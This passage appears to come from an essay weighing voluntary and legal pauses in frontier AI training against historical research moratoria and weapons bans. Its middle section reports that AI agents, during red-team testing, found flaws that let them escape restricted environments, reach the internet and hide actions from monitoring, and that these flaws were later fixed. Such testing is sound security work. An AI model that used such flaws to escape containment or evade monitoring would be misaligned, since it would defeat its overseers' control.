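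He also thinks that a leading company can get its rivals to follow its example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His evidence is that competitors copied Anthropic's practices after losing job candidates who gave those practices as a reason. That may work for safety practices that take little money or effort, but a rival has much less reason to copy a delay if doing so means giving up the lead.

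These pauses disprove the claim that no company will ever stop alone, but they were small. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. If it kept doing this, Lifland's group expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay full automation by about two months.

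Outsiders also struggle to check such pauses. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic did disclose the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm the dates if their agreement lets them publish what they see.

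OpenAI's pause is the best evidence against the claim that nobody learns anything during a pause. Over those 11 days, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web. OpenAI told The Tribune that the flaws let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Engineers fixed them before training resumed.

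OpenAI might have found the flaws without pausing. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several others in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. But the pause kept the most capable models from training behind faulty defences while engineers looked for the flaws. Patel's warning about secrecy still applies, since METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

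### Earlier moratoria and weapons bans

Silk recounts that many people in the 1920s and 1930s called for moratoriums on scientific research because they feared it would destroy jobs, but no moratorium took place. The people who called for them named no particular experiment and offered no way to tell who was complying.

Biologists did manage to pause some DNA experiments. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

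The biologists had several advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants, and hardly any company depended on the results. Only a few companies can train frontier models today, which makes a pause easier, but their investors expect a return. The biologists also named the experiments they were pausing and planned a meeting so that nobody had to wait indefinitely, and AI companies could do the same.

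Weapons bans have lasted much longer, with mixed results. An AI researcher who helped publish a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons defended such bans in The Conversation. He pointed out that China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before a UN ban took effect in 1998, and that no army was using them in battle when he wrote. Countries had also destroyed 46 million landmines under the treaty against them, although several major powers never joined. This partial success is good evidence against premise 4 for weapons that do their harm one at a time.

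The race game may explain why some bans hold better than others. Blinding lasers don't win wars, so W is small and a country gains little by cheating. Biological weapons seemed more valuable to the Soviet Union, which cheated on a convention that had no inspectors. Superintelligence might be worth more to a government than either, so a ban on it would need inspections much more than the ban on blinding lasers does.
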